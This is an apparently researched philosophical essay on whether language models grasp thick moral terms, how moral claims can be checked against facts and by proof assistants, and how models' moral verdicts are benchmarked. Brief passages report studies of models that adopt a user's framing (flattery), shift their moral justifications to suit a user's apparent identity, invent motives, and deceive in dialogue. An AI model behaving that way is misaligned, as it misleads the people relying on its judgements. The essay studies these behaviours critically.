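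*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures of deception with people's ratings of how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The ratings agreed best with a measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, and less well with a count of false statements. This gives some support to the idea that a neutral pattern lies behind "deceptive", but a correlation over four tasks doesn't show that the measure picks out the same cases that people would call deceptive. For example, people who plan a surprise party also leave someone with false beliefs, but few would call them dishonest.

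### If a model gets the new cases right

A language model seems like McDowell's outsider, because it has never been left waiting for help. Suppose that a model with only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, could identify callousness in new cases as well as a thoughtful person can. It may have found a neutral pattern, in which case the second step of McDowell's argument is false. Or it may have absorbed the evaluative outlook from the reproach and sympathy in what people write, in which case it was never an outsider.

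Text carries a good deal of evaluation. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that the words a thick term appears with in large collections of text predict how easily people can cancel its evaluation. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, used the modifiers "truly" and "really" to help distinguish evaluative adjectives such as "courageous" and "awful" from descriptive ones such as "narrow". A network that learns to predict text has ample opportunity to learn such patterns.

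Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that models grasp moral concepts before developers do anything to align them with human values. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, and training on text gives a model these connections. McDowell thinks an outsider doesn't see why unfairness matters, and he could reply that someone might know all these connections and still not see it.

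*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes six probes, simple detectors that each use a model's internal activity to identify one kind of moral content, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. The six categories overlapped without merging into a single "moral" signal, and their arrangement seemed to reflect the statistics of the training text. The arrangement didn't show a grouping predicted by a well-known psychological theory, though the test was too small to rule that grouping out. These results fit the idea that models absorb an outlook from text, but a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it chooses a word.

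Three experiments would provide more direct evidence:

- **Removing the evaluation from the training text.** Researchers could train a small model on text without praise, blame or emotional reactions, teach it "callous" from labelled cases, and test it on cases where neutral and evaluative similarities point in different directions. Success would count against McDowell. The difficulty is that text of this kind hardly exists, since even "she rang for three hours" reads as a reproach.
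- **Suppressing the evaluation inside a finished model.** Researchers could look for internal activity that distinguishes favourable from unfavourable descriptions and suppress it, much as Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity that tracked truth. If the model could still identify callous acts, its use of the word wouldn't depend on that evaluation. If it lost "callous" but kept "nocturnal", it probably would.
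- **Changing how the model classifies one act.** *CounterMoral* (2026) includes edits of this type. One makes a model describe paying for an item that someone else left behind as "interference" instead of "generosity". Researchers could check whether the model then also disapproved of the act and reclassified similar ones, such as paying a stranger's bus fare. If only the edited sentence changed, the model would seem to have stored a phrase and not a concept.

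Until someone runs such experiments, absorption is the more plausible explanation of a model's success, because models learn from text that is full of evaluation. Their success is therefore weak evidence against McDowell's argument.

But a speaker can absorb an outlook without sharing it. An anthropologist can learn to use a community's moral words by imagining how its members see things. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the identity a user seemed to have. A model like that has absorbed many outlooks and moves between them. It might use "callous" the daughter's way when she asks and the manager's way when the manager asks, and both uses could be competent.

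### How models rate character and motive

A model can also describe someone with the same word people would use and still misjudge that person. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 read about a doctor who learned that a colleague was billing an insurer for more services than the colleague had provided. The models rated the doctor on 16 traits, such as honesty, kindness, fairness and courage, and on 12 possible motives. Their moral judgements resembled people's, but they attributed different motives to the doctor than people did.

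That warning applies particularly to "callous", because the word depends on what the manager cared about. A model might call the manager callous, as most people would, but base that verdict on the mistaken and unsupported assumption that the manager wanted to punish difficult residents. The daughter could find this out by asking the model which motives its verdict relies on and what in her account supports them.

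*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports the more specific bias its title describes, using workplace scenarios. A model with that bias would be more likely to miss cruelty than to invent it. But people's ratings aren't a perfect standard, since people can be too quick to see malice in a colleague. Callousness also doesn't require malice, and a manager who never thought about the residents at night may have had no ill will towards them.

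### Words that a speaker may refuse

Some people refuse to use a thick word even when its descriptive conditions are met. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. She concluded that neutral facts can entail an evaluation. Her critics object that, by the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that a dance is an overt sexual display must also agree that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way, yet many people see nothing bad in such a dance. Foot's defenders can answer that a word may still apply when someone refuses to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone won't call it one.

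"Chaste" shows that denying the claim doesn't help either. People who see no special merit in sexual restraint are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", to deny it, or to ask whether she is. Väyrynen can easily explain this, because denials and questions usually still convey what speakers take for granted. For example, "I don't regret joining the party" still implies that the speaker joined. Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, needs a separate explanation for each case. He suggests that saying Isolde "isn't chaste" hints that she is "unchaste", while asking whether she is chaste treats chastity as something a person could really have. Väyrynen's explanation is simpler, but he still has to explain why nearly every use of some words conveys an evaluation that isn't part of their meaning.

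Suppose two widowed residents of the care home, both of sound mind, start a sexual relationship, and a carer records "lewd behaviour" in the notes. A relative asks a model whether the behaviour was lewd. Answering yes would pass on the carer's disapproval, while answering no would suggest that the residents are innocent of something shameful. The model would do better to describe what the residents did and explain that "lewd" adds a condemnation the relative may not share.

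The analyses differ on why. If the evaluation is part of the meaning, the model has no warrant for calling behaviour "lewd" unless such behaviour is bad in some way. If Väyrynen is right, the model might have a warrant for the literal claim and still have good reason not to use the word.

Models learn "lewd" and "chaste" from the writers of their training text, including some who used the words with complete conviction. If writers have regularly applied a word like "lewd" to some kind of conduct, that's good evidence that the conduct meets the word's descriptive conditions, but no evidence that they were right to condemn it. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use thick words without asking whether they should. He thought they could have moral knowledge and could lose it by reflecting, because reflection might make them give up the concepts in which they expressed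 it.

A model's training text also includes writers who have rejected such words, so a model can usually produce the criticism when someone asks for it. It's less clear whether the model will raise the criticism when the user takes the word for granted. Testers could describe the two residents neutrally in one question and use "lewd" in another. If the model disapproved only in the second case, it would have taken its evaluation from the user's choice of words.

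The same problem can arise with words that most people find unobjectionable. A manager who thinks that sentimentality ruins care homes might reject "callous" as an insult for people who make decisions by calculation. The daughter would then have to argue that managers ought to be moved by residents' suffering, because proving that the manager was indifferent wouldn't settle the dispute. It also wouldn't help much if the manager and the model both used the word "fair". *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a user and a model can use the same word with different meanings, and argues that a model should give a specific reason when it changes its view, because the reason shows how it is using the word.

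### The complaint that developers use thin standards

Critics often complain that developers train and test models mainly against thin standards, such as which of two answers is better or whether an answer is acceptable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this complaint about post-training, much of which relies on people's preferences between answers. A preference records that someone ranked A above B but not why. One grader may prefer an answer because it is truthful and another because it is tactful, and the model gets the same signal from both. The paper also criticises written principles, because ordinary text doesn't specify what counts as a value or how to apply it in a new situation. Its example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

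*Accounting for Context* (2026) makes a similar criticism of researchers who study how machines should handle conflicting ethical theories. It argues that they represent each theory thinly and leave out the thick commitments that explain how and why the theory supports its verdicts.

Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which would represent the reasons behind people's values and distinguish lasting values from passing wants. If someone asked for help with their health, for example, an assistant might find out that they wanted vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

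A developer could reply that some targets and tests already use thick words. "Honest" is a standard example of a thick term, and developers commonly want their models to be honest. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked people and models to rank five responses to each of seven dilemmas, then scored the rankings for virtues such as truthfulness, courage and justice. For each virtue, they proposed an order of the responses and kept it only if at least 95 per cent of more than 100 respondents confirmed it. The test therefore shows which virtues a model's choices favour where people agree about the words, but not whether the model can tell courage from recklessness when people disagree.

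Thick standards also have a disadvantage that thin ones lack, because a grader who has to decide whether an answer is "decent" or "respectful" brings a whole outlook to the task. "Chaste" would once have seemed an equally natural standard. People can use thin words such as "wrong" to ask whether they should be using the thick ones.

The complaint is therefore more convincing about missing reasons than about missing words. Developers could address much of it by having graders record the fact and the consideration that decided each judgement. If a grader marked down the answer about the manager, the developer would know whether the grader thought "callous" lacked evidence or merely sounded unkind.

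## Checking a moral claim against the facts

If two care-home managers halved their night staff for the same reasons, sent families the same letter and saw the same results, then either both acted wrongly or neither did. Two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral fact, a principle philosophers call supervenience. Almost every school of ethics accepts it.

Supervenience leaves open which facts matter and which way they count. Someone who thought managers should always hide staffing cuts would also judge the two managers alike. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers now call this the is-ought gap, and usually take it to mean that factual premises alone never entail a moral conclusion. The rotas and the letter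 can prove that the manager misled the families, but concluding that the manager ought not to have done so also requires a moral premise about misleading people.

A. N. Prior pointed out apparent exceptions in 1960. A factual statement entails any "either–or" statement that contains it, so "The home halved its night staff" entails "Either the home halved its night staff or the manager acted wrongly." But this doesn't help the daughter, because to conclude that the manager acted wrongly, she would have to show that the home didn't halve its night staff.

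Alan Gewirth made a more serious attempt to start from premises that aren't moral. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant every other agent the same right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates the argument for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step. Isabelle verified the proof only after Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had added premises that Gewirth left unstated. One is, roughly, that agents ought to pursue whatever they necessarily regard as good, if it is possible, so the argument has an "ought" in it before it reaches any rights. Gewirth's defenders can reply that this is only an "ought" from the agent's own point of view. But the encoding attaches it to a state of affairs and not to a person,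 which makes it easier to move from "my freedom ought to exist" to "nobody ought to interfere with my freedom", the step a critic would object to.

Facts can therefore count more strongly against a moral claim than for it. If the home never cut its staff, the daughter loses her reason for calling the letter wrong, though it might be wrong for another reason. The claim that the letter was dishonest is easier to refute, because proof that the manager believed the letter would be enough. But however many documents the daughter has, she also needs a moral premise to conclude that the letter was wrong.

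### Taking the verdict apart

Anyone who wants to check a moral claim, whether a person or a model made it, can go through five steps:

1. List the factual premises.
2. Find a source for each.
3. State the moral premise.
4. Test whether the conclusion follows.
5. Look for omitted facts that would reverse it.

For the claim that the manager's letter was wrong, the first three steps might produce this:

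| Premise | Where to check it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The home cut its night staff from four to two | Rotas and payroll | Agency carers filled both places |
| The manager told the families that nothing had changed | The letter | Somebody else wrote it |
| The manager knew about the cut at the time | Dated emails and minutes | The manager wrote before head office announced the cut |
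| The cut put residents at greater risk | Call-bell logs from before and after | The two remaining carers answered just as fast |
| A manager who knowingly gives families false reassurance about a change that puts residents at greater risk acts wrongly | Moral argument, not records | A case in which doing so would be right |

The conclusion follows, but the model's claim was broader. Its condemnation of "what the manager did" seems to cover the cut, and the premises don't establish that the manager made the cut or could have avoided it. They also don't establish what the manager cared about, so "callous" has no support yet. "Dishonest" follows from the first three premises if it means only that the manager knowingly misled people. Whether it needs an evaluative premise as well depends on whether thick words can be split into a description and an evaluation.

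Models may be worse at stating a moral premise than at applying one. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested the two tasks separately. Models first had to derive a precept for a situation from an abstract value such as loyalty, and then had to judge whether an action satisfied a precept. When 18 open models wrote out their own reasoning, 17 scored lower on deriving precepts than on applying them. Gemma 3-12B scored 80 per cent on deriving them and 98 per cent on applying them. However, the scores came from a trained classifier that was right on only about three-quarters of test examples, so the direction of the difference is more believable than the exact figures. The study also left out reasoning models, and newer systems may do better.

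An omitted fact can reverse the verdict in two ways. It can stop a reason from counting at all. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) gives the example of a patient who refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by fever. Respect for autonomy would normally count against treating someone who refuses, but this refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision. An omitted fact can also outweigh a reason that still counts. Suppose the police suspected a carer of poisoning residents, and asked the manager to send the letter so that the carer wouldn't notice a change in the rota. All four factual premises could still be true, but many people would no longer call the letter wrong.

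The daughter could deal with such cases by adding "unless there was a weightier reason" to the moral premise. She would then need a fifth factual premise, that no such reason existed, but no single document could prove it and she couldn't search exhaustively. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately may taste awful together, so finding the best salad means considering every combination, and 30 ingredients allow more than a billion. Omitted facts can combine in the same way, so a checker has to stop before considering every combination, preferably after considering the facts most likely to exist and most likely to matter.

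A good way to find the facts that matter to a moral claim is to argue the other side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model as having verified its verdict if it constructs the strongest possible argument for the person it eventually condemns. Models seem capable of much of this work, though they may not do it unprompted. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), their lists of considerations included 83 to 89 per cent of those in human-written lists. But when Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave four models 100 everyday dilemmas, up to 31 per cent of the reasoning, depending on the model, named at most one person with a stake in the outcome, and up to 72 per cent mentioned no unknowns before recommending an action. When the models were instructed to list the people affected and say what was uncertain, the first figure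 fell to under 1 per cent and the second to between 1 and 24 per cent. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the instructions asked for exactly what the test counted. A model can also mention an unknown without identifying the one that matters.

### Fact-checking a sentence that also judges

Fact-checkers usually decline to rate opinions, and automated systems often filter them out before looking for evidence. This works well for "The manager was awful" but badly for "The manager hid a dangerous cut", which combines a judgement with a claim that records could refute. Skipping the sentence could let a falsehood through, and rating all of it "true" appears to endorse the judgement as well. It is better to rate separately whether the manager hid the cut and how waiting times changed afterwards, and to say what standard of risk "dangerous" assumes.

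Automated checkers commonly classify claims as supported by the evidence, refuted by it or undecided. Given the daughter's letter and the rotas, a checker would classify "nothing has changed" as refuted. It would classify "The manager didn't care" as undecided, and a system that had to choose between true and false would be guessing.

A model's record on general factual questions is a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes of this kind. Those questions have public answers, such as dates and places, whereas nothing in a model's training covers this particular home. The more likely errors are adding a fact the daughter never supplied and treating her guess as something she saw. Both can easily happen with motives, as the experiment about the doctor and the false billing suggests. Comparing the model's answer with the daughter's message, sentence by sentence, would catch an invented motive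 but wouldn't show whether the message was accurate.

### How probable the conclusion is

Suppose the daughter gives each of the four factual premises a probability of 0.95 and the moral premise 0.90. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

Logicians call an argument valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Even if each premise seems likely to be true, the chance that the argument is unsound can be more than one in four.

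The conclusion is at least as probable as the premises are together, so its probability is at least 0.73, because the conclusion of a valid argument must be true whenever all the premises are. The conclusion could also be true when a premise is false. Even if the cut hadn't increased the risk, the letter might still have been wrong because the families were paying for four carers. If there is an even chance that the letter was wrong when at least one premise is false, the probability of the conclusion is 0.73 + (0.27 × 0.5), or about 0.87.

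The premises may not be independent, but the floor can't fall below 0.70 however they are connected, because the chances of error, 0.05 for each of the four factual premises and 0.10 for the moral one, add up to 0.30. If the four factual premises are either all true or all false, the floor rises to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. But then a single discovery, such as that the daughter had confused two homes, would remove all four at once.

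Checking the records can raise the floor to at most 0.90, which it reaches when all the factual premises are certain. If each has a probability of 0.99, the floor is about 0.86. Raising it above 0.90 requires moral argument.

A floor of 0.73 is too low for a model to say flatly "It was wrong" to a family that is about to report the manager. A higher number might not be enough either, because people object to flat assertions based only on odds, as with the lottery ticket. The model also shouldn't say "73 per cent", because nobody measured the inputs, and the 0.90 for the moral premise isn't a frequency of anything. It would do better to name the premise most likely to be false, so that the daughter knows which document to look for. It could say, "The letter looks wrong to me, provided the manager already knew about the cut."

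### Checking arguments by machine

Computers are good at the fourth step, testing whether a conclusion follows, but the moral premises have to come from somewhere else. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to formalize a version of Kant's rule that people should act only on principles everyone could follow. The formalization is written in a deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A search for counterexamples showed that the rule didn't follow from the logic alone, so Singh bridged the is-ought gap by adding the rule to the code as an axiom.

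Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited and listed the assumptions it had used. To lie is to knowingly say something false for a purpose that depends on somebody believing it, and if everyone said the same false thing, nobody would believe it. The manager's letter fits these assumptions, because families would stop believing such letters if every manager sent false reassurance. The same system permits jokes, which don't depend on being believed, and lying to a murderer who conceals his intentions. But Singh admits that a liar can escape the rule by adding details to the description of the act, as in "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", and that the system can't determine which details are morally relevant.

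The choice of logic matters too. A manager ought not to cut staff to an unsafe level, but a manager who has done so ought to tell the families. Simple deontic logics handle such second-best duties badly, because in the ideal situation they describe there would be nothing to tell. LogiKEy, the framework presented in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019), lets researchers change the logic, the ethical theory or the case and run the proof again. The result may show which assumption to question without showing which one to give up. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) encodes Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", a paradox about the value of different populations. It suggests weakening the assumption that "better than" is transitive instead of abandoning it, but leaves it to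 philosophers to say whether this makes the conclusion more or less persuasive.

Singh wrote the formulas by hand, but later systems have language models write them. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which GPT-3.5 explained why acts such as crushing a frog were wrong. The model translated its explanation into a logical language, and a solver tried to prove from it that the act violated a moral rule the researchers had supplied. If the solver failed, the model added missing premises and the process repeated.

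| Share of explanations that passed the solver's check | 166 easier statements | 145 harder statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22.9% | 10.3% |
| The new system before any repairs | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| After three rounds of repairs | 65.1% | 55.2% |

In a sample that people examined, 82.1 per cent of the explanations that still failed lacked a premise. The repairs improved the logic much more than the moral judgement. On the easier statements, the system's score for naming the right kind of violation rose only from 52.8 to 57.6 out of 100, while people scored 85.1. The proofs were also less strict than the word "proof" suggests, because the solver matched terms by similarity. It could count "pushing force" as "physical harm", even though a gentle push may do no harm, because the two phrases scored 0.82 for similarity, well above the threshold of 0.5.

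Farjami and colleagues combined this approach with LogiKEy and tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on 103 problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics. The best combination, GPT-4o with a simple deontic logic in which obligation implies permission, produced valid explanations for 80 problems (77.67 per cent) within three rounds of repair. Both models performed poorly with first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", which has no built-in notion of obligation. The problems were short and neatly structured, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a distressed relative's message.

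How these systems repair a failed proof is a bigger concern. In the case of the feverish patient, GPT-4o completed one argument by adding that the duty to promote well-being "takes precedence" when a refusal isn't autonomous. Under another logic, it added a different premise. Both premises are plausible, but they are moral claims that the model added to complete the proof. Given the verdict on the manager, such a system could add "Managers who cut staff are callous" and report a valid argument. People therefore need to inspect the added premises most closely, even though the solver has verified the argument.

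Translation into logic is another weak point. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) discards translations that contradict themselves or give ambiguous answers, but warns that a translation can run without errors and still misstate the original. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the main bottleneck in automated legal reasoning. If a model translated "told the families nothing had changed" as "told the families nothing", the solver would check a different accusation.

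De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a solver for a narrower purpose. They extracted 185 moral dilemmas from classic novels and kept the 156 in which, according to the solver, a person could fulfil either duty but not both. They then trained a small Gemma model on these dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. The model became more decisive, but its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. The solver had confirmed only that the duties, as encoded, conflicted, and neither it nor the training established which duty should take precedence.

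### When only one side has told the story

Some of the daughter's testimony is good evidence, because she has the letter in front of her and may have the rotas. She is less able to know what the manager knew, and even less able to know what the manager cared about. A model that receives her account in one message should not give every sentence the same weight.

The model should also be careful about what it infers from what she leaves out. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance, before she wrote, that the manager had fought the cut. If he or she had, suppose the employee would have heard about it and mentioned it only one time in ten. Her silence then lowers the chance to about 28 per cent. If she had sat in on the meetings with head office and would have mentioned it nine times in ten, her silence would lower the chance to about 4 per cent. The model can find out which situation it is in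 by asking how she knows.

Models sometimes adopt the user's framing of a case. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their model on 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice. By the model's own scoring, its answers accepted the user's framing in 5.2 per cent of posts before training and 7.5 per cent after. A larger model's scores of the same answers also showed an increase, but the two models' estimates of the rate differed widely. The model sided with the narrator about as often after training as before. Some of this may be flattery, but even a model with no tendency to flatter has only the facts that one person chose to include.

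The model can ask the daughter for the manager's version, but this often won't help, because she may not know it or may give a weak version. The model can still say what the manager would need to show, such as that agency carers had replaced the missing staff, so that the daughter can check it. But it shouldn't present an excuse it has made up as something that probably happened, because an imagined defence isn't evidence for the manager.

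### When only a conditional claim is warranted

When a model has only one side's account and no documents, the strongest claim it can make is often "If the manager knew about the cut and it put residents at greater risk, sending that letter was wrong." If the condition covers all four factual premises, the claim depends only on the moral premise, and its floor is 0.90 instead of 0.73. The daughter or an inspector can then establish the facts and draw the conclusion.

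A conditional claim may be false even when the facts in it are true, if the condition leaves out something decisive, such as the police request. A worried reader may also miss the condition and take the claim as a condemnation. A model that put "if" in front of every judgement would be useless. In an ethics class where the teacher stipulates the facts, it can answer that the letter was wrong. It can do the same when both sides agree on the facts, as long as it can defend the moral premise.

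A conditional claim is useful if it identifies what would settle the matter. *Know Your Limits* proposes a method for undecided legal questions that starts from the facts a solver has verified and finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would decide the case either way. A model could similarly tell the daughter that her account leaves open whether the manager was callous. It could add that proof the manager read the call-bell logs and did nothing would support the word, while emails in which the manager begged head office to restore the staff would count heavily against it.

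## Tests of models' moral verdicts and reasons

The daughter would need to know how a model has done on other cases to tell whether it is any good at judging conduct like the manager's, because the rotas and letters can only show what the manager did. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested models' moral abilities, and estimated that the number of such studies was doubling about every 14 months. All but one of the studies tested the models' verdicts, but fewer than half looked at the quality of the reasons.

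### Agreement with people

Researchers usually score models' verdicts against a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts, as they did in 52 of the 69 studies. An early example is ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Models classify short descriptions of behaviour, and researchers count how often the models' answers match the labels people gave. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes research in which Delphi's verdicts leaned towards liberal Western views and put autonomy ahead of community.

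Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the weakness of such tests with an analogy. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller. They also cite a 2022 study in which models beat people on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts.

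A single score can also hide where a model fails. Suppose a test has 900 easy cases, such as whether it's wrong to steal from a blind person, and 100 contested ones. A model agrees with the answer key on 98 per cent of the easy cases and 60 per cent of the contested ones:

(900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.60) ÷ 1,000 = 0.942

The first model's overall score is 94.2 per cent. A second model that scored 95 per cent on the easy cases and 90 per cent on the contested ones would score 94.5 per cent overall, so the two would look almost identical. The daughter already knows that stealing from blind people is wrong. If her question about the manager is contested, the relevant figure for the first model is its 60 per cent score on contested cases.

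Even that figure depends on who wrote the answer key. Suppose 55 per cent of people think a certain act is wrong and 45 per cent think it isn't. If five people are chosen at random for a panel, most of them will hold the minority view about 41 per cent of the time. On cases like this, a model could gain or lose marks just because the researchers recruited a different panel.

Models can also agree with people about which way a consideration counts but not about how much. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes a study of 52 models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models' preferences tended to be closer to people's, but models' preferences were often more extreme. On a scale of how strongly one feature affects the choice, people scored about 0.6 and GPT-4 more than 0.9. A test that recorded only which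 option people and models preferred would not detect this difference.

In another study in the review, seven models judged more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Llama 2 condemned the writer in 79.2 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9 per cent. The models' combined verdicts came close to the human consensus, though no single model's did. The daughter therefore has a reason to consult several models, but this doesn't help her if she has only one and doesn't know whether it tends to condemn people or clear them.

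### Whether ethics can be benchmarked

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark scores answers to a set of test cases, and they think the scoring requires correct answers that nobody is entitled to assume.

LaCroix and Luccioni first criticise researchers who test models on moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem. In one version, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but wouldn't push. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on overall welfare, would do both, while followers of Kant would at least refuse to push. Philosophers use such cases to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.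 LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that using these dilemmas as exam questions is a mistake, because they are designed to have no right answers.

The Moral Machine, an online game, collected people's opinions on whom a self-driving car should spare. An answer key based on those opinions only describes what people say. Concluding that a car ought to act that way requires a further moral premise, because of the is-ought gap. Companies also have a commercial reason to choose a key that favors passengers, since customers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers.

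The general argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are none, there is nothing to check a model's verdicts against. Even if there are, a benchmark can't cover the "long tail", the endless variety of rare situations that a model might meet. A mistake in an unfamiliar moral situation can hurt someone, whereas a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position at worst loses a game.

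The requirement in the first half of this argument is too strict for a benchmark. Constructivists and expressivists also distinguish well-supported verdicts from careless ones, and relativists could score a model against the standards of a named group, such as a care inspectorate. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to accepting this when they recommend that researchers talk about values and state whose values they mean.

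The second half applies to every exam. No driving test can include every road, just as no medical exam can include every patient. Examiners sample widely and supervise beginners, and we still accept that driving can be tested. The long tail of rare cases does limit what a pass shows, especially where rare mistakes do serious harm. LaCroix and Luccioni are therefore right that a benchmark score doesn't measure how ethical a system is. The score can still be informative about something narrower if the researchers say whose answers they used and which kinds of case they covered.

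### Performance and competence

Even with a perfect answer key, a model's test score wouldn't show why its answers are right. Someone who detests all care-home managers is right when he calls a dishonest one dishonest, but he'd say the same of an honest one. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

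The distinction matters most when people rely on a model in situations that nobody has tested. An article by the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. If the model has merely learned which answers people like, its good record on familiar cases is little evidence that it will do well on unfamiliar ones. There is more reason to expect good decisions if it responds to need, urgency and the chance of success.

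*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises three obstacles to testing competence that Haas and her co-authors identify. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model reasoning about a case can look the same as one reproducing patterns from its training data. A model that condemns the manager's letter may be repeating a pattern from thousands of stories about corporate cover-ups, most of which have a villain.

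The second obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral. Whether the manager should have told the families about the cut might depend on how risky it was, how long it would last and what the families could have done. Changing one of these can change how much another matters, so a few test cases can't show how a model handles them all.

The third is pluralism. People across the world use these models, which can answer from conflicting moral perspectives. A model that gives a Kantian answer to one user and a utilitarian answer to another may be adapting sensibly, or it may have no settled view. Testers have to decide in advance which kinds of variation to accept.

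The roadmap calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test of the care-home verdict could use a case that resembles a familiar cover-up but lacks what makes a cover-up wrong. For example, the manager writes that nothing has changed when two of the four night carers have left, but the families themselves asked the home to replace those carers with a monitoring system that works better. A model that still condemned the letter would probably be responding to the story's resemblance to a cover-up. A confirmatory test would look for positive evidence of competence, such as by checking across many different settings whether the model's verdict depends on what the manager knows.

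Such tests could support a claim that a model is competent in the roadmap's sense without showing that it cares about anyone or can answer for its verdict. The daughter would not need the model to do either if she wanted only a reliable judgement.

### Reasonable verdicts instead of correct ones

Snoswell and colleagues would give up accuracy as the main measure. They think that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so outside extreme cases there is no correct answer for testers to use. Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because a group can vote for an inconsistent set of judgements even if each member is consistent. Suppose three annotators agree that the manager's letter was wrong if, and only if, the manager knew about the cut and the cut put residents at greater risk:

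| Annotator | Did the manager know? | Did the cut raise the risk? | Was the letter wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that matched the majority on every question would therefore contradict itself. If it instead reasoned correctly from the majority's first two answers, its third answer would be marked wrong.

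Snoswell and colleagues propose testing for what people expect of one another in a society with many moral outlooks, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. On their account, a reasonable agent has four characteristics:

1. Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
2. It can justify them with adequate reasons.
3. It treats morally similar situations consistently.
4. When it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

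People can cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it, because they can predict how it will respond to reasons and guard against its errors. If a model wrongly called the manager dishonest because the daughter had misdated the letter, its mistake would be reasonable, but it would not be if the model did so because the manager had a foreign name.

The difficulty is deciding which verdicts are acceptable. In a society that thought frail people had no right to know about risks, "The letter was fine" would be clearly acceptable. Snoswell and colleagues have reduced the need for moral judgement in testing, though not removed it, since people who disagree about exactly which answer is right can often agree that some answers are outrageous.

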